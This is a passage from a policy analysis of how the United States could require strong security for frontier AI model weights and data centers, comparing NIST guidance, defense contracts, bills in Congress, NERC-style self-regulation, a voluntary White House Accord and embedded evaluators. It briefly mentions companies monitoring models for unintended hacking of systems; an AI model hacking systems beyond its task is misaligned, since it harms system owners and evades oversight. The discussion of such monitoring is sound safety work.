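3. NIST cannot make them.
4. The agencies that could make them are slow.

If all four premises are true, a strong standard is unlikely to bind companies in time. Taken strictly, the argument goes too far, because companies will pay for some protection without a rule. It is much more convincing when applied to the expensive measures needed against the best intelligence services.

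#### Is strong protection needed so soon?

IAPS judges that the data centers companies are now building are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. It also found that American operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent from 2022 to 2024, so each year of delay leaves more buildings to fix. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach the top level on RAND's security scale by 2028 or 2029.

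One objection is that stolen weights soon go out of date. If a better model comes out every few months, a thief with one copy has an advantage for perhaps a year, so the United States might be able to wait until 2031 for a binding standard.

That may be true of a single theft, but IAPS points out that Chinese state hackers have stayed in important American networks undetected for months or years. An intruder who stays that long can copy each new model as the company finishes it, or sabotage one. Still, nobody knows how much damage this would do by 2029. The task force chose its date partly because it expects AI companies to automate their own research soon.

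#### Will companies pay without a requirement?

A company has an obvious reason to protect model weights that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and doing so may also win it customers. Freshfields says defense contractors who invested early in meeting the Pentagon's security rules gained "a valuable competitive edge". IAPS expects a data-center standard to help companies show investors, insurers and customers that their security is good.

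The company bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion, and that a shielded building would reduce the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. On average, the building would save the company $100 million and the country as a whole $500 million. If it cost an extra $200 million, the company would lose money by building it, even though the country would benefit overall. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever much of the harm falls on others.

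The defense contractors' advantage also depended on the Pentagon requiring security. Even then, many contractors did not do enough. Poireault cites an October 2025 report by the security company CyberSheath, which found that only 1 percent of defense contractors felt fully prepared for outside audits. CyberSheath sells compliance help, so it benefits from a low number, and small contractors such as machine shops are a poor guide to what a rich AI company would do.

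AI companies will probably pay for protection against criminals and careless insiders, because those threaten their business. They are less likely to slow down their research to stop a foreign intelligence service, particularly if their competitors don't slow down too.

#### Does it matter that NIST cannot compel companies?

NIST has no legal power to make companies follow its guidance, but the guidance can influence them before it becomes binding. In November 2024, nine months after NIST finished SP 800-223, Amazon's cloud business published a guide to building supercomputer systems that follow it, though no rule required Amazon to do so. AWS News' *Building a secure and compliant HPC environment on AWS* (2024) summarizes the guide.

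A company designing a building in 2027 would have a stronger reason to follow a draft overlay. If it expected contracts to include the requirements later, it could meet them in the original design and avoid an expensive rebuild. Crowell & Moring expects the Defense Department's AI requirements to influence the wider market and possibly become a de facto industry standard. NIST encourages federal agencies to track its drafts closely for planning, so agencies that buy AI services may start asking suppliers about them.

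This influence has limits. Amazon's guide explains how to use services that Amazon already sells, so publishing it cost far less than shielding a wall. The July draft is also too vague to build from. An architect can't work out how thick a wall should be from advice to use zero trust. For now, the SL5 overlay is more useful to a company designing a secure building.

Companies also have to believe that the requirements will take effect. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments four months before they were due to become mandatory, and the Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before its first deadline. A company that had prepared early for either would have spent money its competitors saved, so waiting for the final text now looks fairly sensible.

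#### Could agencies move faster?

The Defense Department may not need to spend four years on a rule. Section 1513 lets the Secretary amend the contracting regulations "or take other similar action", according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). Officials might therefore be able to write security terms into individual contracts with the leading AI companies, most of which already sell to the government. They could do so within months, using NIST's existing catalog of controls.

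This is the best objection to the argument because it doesn't depend on companies' goodwill or a new law. But the companies would have to agree to the terms, and they might accept stronger access controls but refuse to rebuild a data center.

The rule for civilian contractors, which will require them to follow NIST's standards and report breaches within 72 hours, is a less encouraging example. The government opened the case in 2017. By October 2026, about nine years later, the rule was nearing completion, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

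Someone also has to check that companies comply. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that CMMC had about 100 outside assessors in May, while experts wanted thousands. The Pentagon expected around 80,000 companies to need an assessment, or about 800 for each assessor. An AI scheme would have far fewer sites to visit, though its assessors would need rarer skills.

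The Defense Department could probably get moderate security terms into contracts with the leading developers by 2028 if its senior officials wanted to. Shielded buildings and specially designed chips would take longer. Even if contracts required them immediately, a company without a suitable building would need a year or two to construct one, and possibly longer to get the chips.

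## Alternatives to a rule written by an agency

Security terms in defense contracts would not cover a company that sells nothing to the government, such as the one in Ohio, and an ordinary rule would not apply to it until 2031 at the earliest. Congress could shorten the wait by writing the main duties into a law and giving an agency a few months to fill in the details. It could also let AI companies write binding standards under a federal supervisor, as power companies do. In September 2026 the White House chose a third approach, in which companies make promises and invite outsiders to check them.

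The first two starting dates in the table assume that Congress passes a law in December 2027, as the 2031 estimate does.

| Question | Law with an interim rule | Supervised industry body | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirement? | Congress, with an agency adding details | The industry, subject to an agency's approval | Each company |
| Who checks? | Agency inspectors or approved assessors | The industry body's auditors | Assessors the company invites |
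| What is the penalty? | Fines or an order to close | Fines that the agency can review | Mostly bad publicity |
| How soon could it start? | June 2028 | May 2030 | It has started |
| What does it need from NIST? | Controls that are ready to copy | A first draft to build on | A precise text to promise to follow |

### A law with a short deadline

Congress has set a short deadline for security rules at private facilities before. In October 2006 it gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim rules for chemical plants that terrorists might attack, and the department published them in April 2007. A law on the same terms for AI data centers would produce a binding rule about three years sooner than the ordinary procedure would.

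Under the chemical law, each plant wrote its own security plan to meet the department's performance standards. The department could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular measure. An owner who ignored the rules risked a fine of up to $25,000 a day or an order to shut the plant.

Checking the plans took much longer than writing the rules. In 2013 GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review its backlog of roughly 3,100 plans. AI developers have far fewer buildings, but a shortage of qualified assessors could still delay reviews.

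Congress could write some of the duties into law itself. For example, a law could require that two people approve every copy of the weights and that any theft be reported to the government within 72 hours of its discovery. Each of these requirements fits in one sentence and doesn't depend on which chips the data center uses.

The agency would need NIST for the technical details. If NIST kept to the fast schedule, it would have published its draft overlay for AI data centers eight months before June 2028 and would publish the final version four months after. The interim rule would probably have to use the high baseline from SP 800-53, and the agency could adopt the overlay when it replaced the interim text.

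### The bills in Congress

None of the main AI safety bills before Congress in 2026 appears to have become law by early December. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members would then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. Most of the bills deal with testing models and contain little about how companies should guard those models.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 5061 on July 21, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)*. The bill would require developers to give NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before releasing it, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A developer that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. That minimum adds up to $36.5 million a year, less than half the estimated cost of training GPT-4. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board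 at NIST.

NSA could use the weights to look for dangerous abilities, but the bill would also create another copy that a spy could steal. PolicyRisk's summary lists no minimum security for the developer's own buildings. The definition of a frontier model in the US Senate's online text (2026) covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A developer could hardly tell from this definition whether its next model was covered, so officials would have to decide each case or write a rule.

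On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Cruz also chairs the committee that has S. 5061.

The same shortcut had failed two weeks earlier for a Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection forces a bill's supporters to find time for a debate and a vote, but it doesn't show that most senators oppose the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on two others,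 from Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley.

An earlier Hawley bill, from September 2025, has the kind of deadline that could speed up an agency's work. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most advanced AI systems, and would fine companies that didn't comply at least $1 million a day. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows no action on the bill since the Senate sent it to committee that month.

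Senate negotiators also drafted a broader bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws, which could make model weights less safe. California's law already requires large developers to publish and follow a security plan, and if Congress replaced it with a law that didn't cover weights, the Ohio company would have fewer duties than it has now. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September.

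In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The act is part of a larger draft by the same two members. This appears to be the draft ArcaMax describes, which would have CAISI write "guidelines, best practices, and voluntary standards" for the security of AI systems. Even the most developed bipartisan plan in the House may therefore leave security standards voluntary. NetChoice, a technology industry group, still objects to the act's audits because it fears they could expose trade secrets.

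A narrower House bill from June would make developers report cybersecurity breaches to the government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). IAPS has called for this kind of reporting.

### How the electric grid does it

A *self-regulatory organization* is a private body that writes rules for its own industry and punishes companies that break them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does this for the electric grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. A standard goes through six steps:

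1. NERC forms a team, mostly of power company engineers, to write a draft. FERC can order it to cover a subject by a deadline.
2. Power companies and other interested groups comment and vote. The draft needs two-thirds of a weighted vote.
3. NERC's independent board adopts the text and sends it to FERC.
4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back with instructions, but cannot rewrite it.
5. The approved standard binds every company that owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid.
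6. NERC and six regional bodies audit the companies and propose fines, which FERC can review.

NERC's standards were voluntary for almost 40 years. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that power companies had broken several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine them. Congress created the present system in August 2005.

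The first binding cybersecurity standards took longer. NERC issued a temporary, voluntary standard in August 2003, and its board adopted a permanent set of standards in May 2006. FERC approved them in January 2008, almost four and a half years after the temporary standard and 29 months after Congress passed the law. That is no faster than the average agency rule in GAO's study, even though NERC had decades of experience. An AI body that took 29 months would have its first standards in May 2030.

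Once a standards body exists, later standards can come much faster. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November 2014, eight months after ordering it.

The early cybersecurity standards also had a serious weakness, because they let each company decide which of its assets were critical enough to need protection. In a 2009 survey by NERC, only 31 percent of responding companies reported having a critical asset. NERC eventually replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria that sort systems into low, medium and high impact, much as NIST does, but companies did not have to comply with them until July 2016. An AI standard that let developers decide which weights were valuable would probably have the same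 problem.

Even NERC's large fines are small compared with the companies' revenue. In 2019 it fined one company $10 million for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the name, but news reports identified Duke Energy, which had revenue of more than $20 billion a year. Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million a day for each violation, and it has since risen with inflation. An AI body would need fines near that maximum, or the power to stop a company from selling its models, to influence a developer that spends billions on one data center.

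### An industry body for AI

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision. The industry would fund the proposed body, and independent experts would review AI models with help from government agencies and national laboratories.

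Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) leaves the body's funding and the SEC's exact role unclear. The White House does not appear to have adopted the plan.

Companies have a reason to support a body like this, because government intervention without one has been unpredictable. After restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the government put similar pressure on OpenAI. According to Lawfare, neither the developers nor the government seems to think this improvised approach is working.

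An AI standards body could build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already coordinates risk management. According to an article in Lawfare, every major American developer except xAI belongs to it. The forum has no legal authority and membership is voluntary, so Congress would have to make membership compulsory before the forum could bind a company that refused to join.

The choice of supervisor matters too. Christopher Covino, a policy fellow at IAPS, prefers the electric grid as a model and wants Congress to create or choose an agency with the technical skill to oversee the industry. The SEC knows brokers well but has little experience with firmware or shielded walls. The Energy Department would be a more natural choice for data centers because its laboratories already protect nuclear secrets.

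NERC is funded by charges on electricity users and doesn't have to follow the federal pay scale. An AI body funded by industry fees and also exempt from that scale would avoid NIST's problem with pay, because it could offer security engineers salaries closer to those at AI companies. It could use NIST's overlay as its first draft, which would save the most time if NIST finished the overlay by 2028.

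The law article *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that industry bodies will become more important in AI because recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge. But companies can also sue private regulators. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the brokerage industry's private regulator, from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI industry body would probably need to give a federal agency the final say over its most serious penalties, which would delay those penalties.

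### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Companies can make voluntary commitments without waiting for Congress. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

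- The company monitors its models' abilities and behavior during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that repairs happen.

The security terms mostly address harm that a model might do to others. Companies are to watch for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to keep their models from hacking systems in unintended ways. Mascellino's description of the four layers does not mention theft of model weights. A company could include weight security in its internal controls, but would not have to. Microsoft and Amazon, which own many of the data centers that AI companies use, are not among the six signatories.

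The Accord has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The text allows for laws or regulations later.

The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that breaks a promise, and investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares. Both depend on how specific the promise was. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to develop "robust internal controls". It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not robust. If a company publicly promised to follow a finished NIST overlay, an auditor could check each control.

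Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is responsible for making the Accord more definite. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among other subjects.

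Emil Michael, a senior defense official and one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents early. The leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but did not name a penalty. The system could help data-center security if companies used it to report stolen weights as well as models that misbehave.

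The task force has not announced a self-regulatory organization. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, former NSA chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen predicts that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, will give the six companies "an implicit green light" to set one up. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the SEC, which oversees FINRA. By early December there was no sign that the companies had formed such a body. Without a law, it could punish only companies that had agreed to join.

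### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside checking has moved faster than the rest of the Accord, partly because it began earlier. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access from inside the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment.

In October Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first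 phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Having outside assessors work in the building is better than having a company assess its own security. They might notice that engineers copy weights onto laptops, which a visitor with a checklist could miss. But the assessors' organizations specialize in how models behave, and a data center also needs someone who can test firmware and try to get past the guards. The assessors are also additional insiders, so the companies have to protect the weights from them too.

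When a bank ignores its examiners, they can go back to an agency that has the power to punish it, but METR can only publish its findings or leave. Anthropic and OpenAI could also end the arrangement, and a developer with worse security might never start one.

California may make it easier to tell which assessors are competent. Lau and colleagues report that in September the state passed laws setting up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Certifying data-center assessors would require a standard to test them on, and NIST hasn't written one yet.

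### Objections to industry-written standards

The most common objection to self-regulation is that companies will write rules that suit themselves. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organization could play a part but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

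In 1980, a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used safety code. It and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic pipes, which lost by four votes. A chip maker could try something similar with a standard for encrypted memory.

Supporters reply that a strong supervisor can correct this. Companies were supposed to apply the power industry's first cybersecurity standards with "reasonable business judgment", but FERC ordered NERC to remove the phrase. Nguyen suggests adding members, including hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These members could complain publicly or to a government overseer if the companies ignored them.

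Strong supervision, however, brings back some of the delay that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The Cato Institute describes how this happened in finance, where Congress gave the SEC more power over private regulators in 1975 after gaps had appeared in their work. The SEC could then change their rules and enforce the law directly. An AI body might come under similar supervision after its first serious failure. Until then, the country would still have a working standard, which it lacks now.

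Even honest companies may agree on a weak standard, because most of them are unlikely to accept a requirement for shielded walls. But companies can be strict with each other when one firm's failure would hurt them all. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, power companies took only nine months to create an institute that inspects their nuclear plants. They knew that another accident could close every plant in the country, and a federal regulator had the power to order the closures. A theft of model weights would hurt competitors less, and nobody has comparable power over AI developers.

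Small firms also complain that a new competitor may not be able to afford guards and auditors, while a large developer can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales. The simplest answer is to base the requirements on how valuable the weights are, so that only the most capable models need the most expensive protection. A company that publishes its weights would not need to protect them from theft, but it would still have to guard against sabotage.

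Finally, any agreement among competitors risks an antitrust lawsuit. In September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally coordinating a slowdown in AI development. An agreement about locks and encryption would be easier to defend because it doesn't restrict what the companies sell. An agreement to keep new data centers closed until they had shielded walls would be riskier because it could reduce the supply of AI and raise its price.

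Federal supervision would also help with antitrust risk. In 2007 the Supreme Court blocked an antitrust case against investment banks because the SEC already regulated the conduct. Congress could give an AI body similar protection in the law that creates it. No such law protects the six companies that signed the Accord, so their lawyers may advise them to keep any shared security standard vague or leave the expensive parts to each company.
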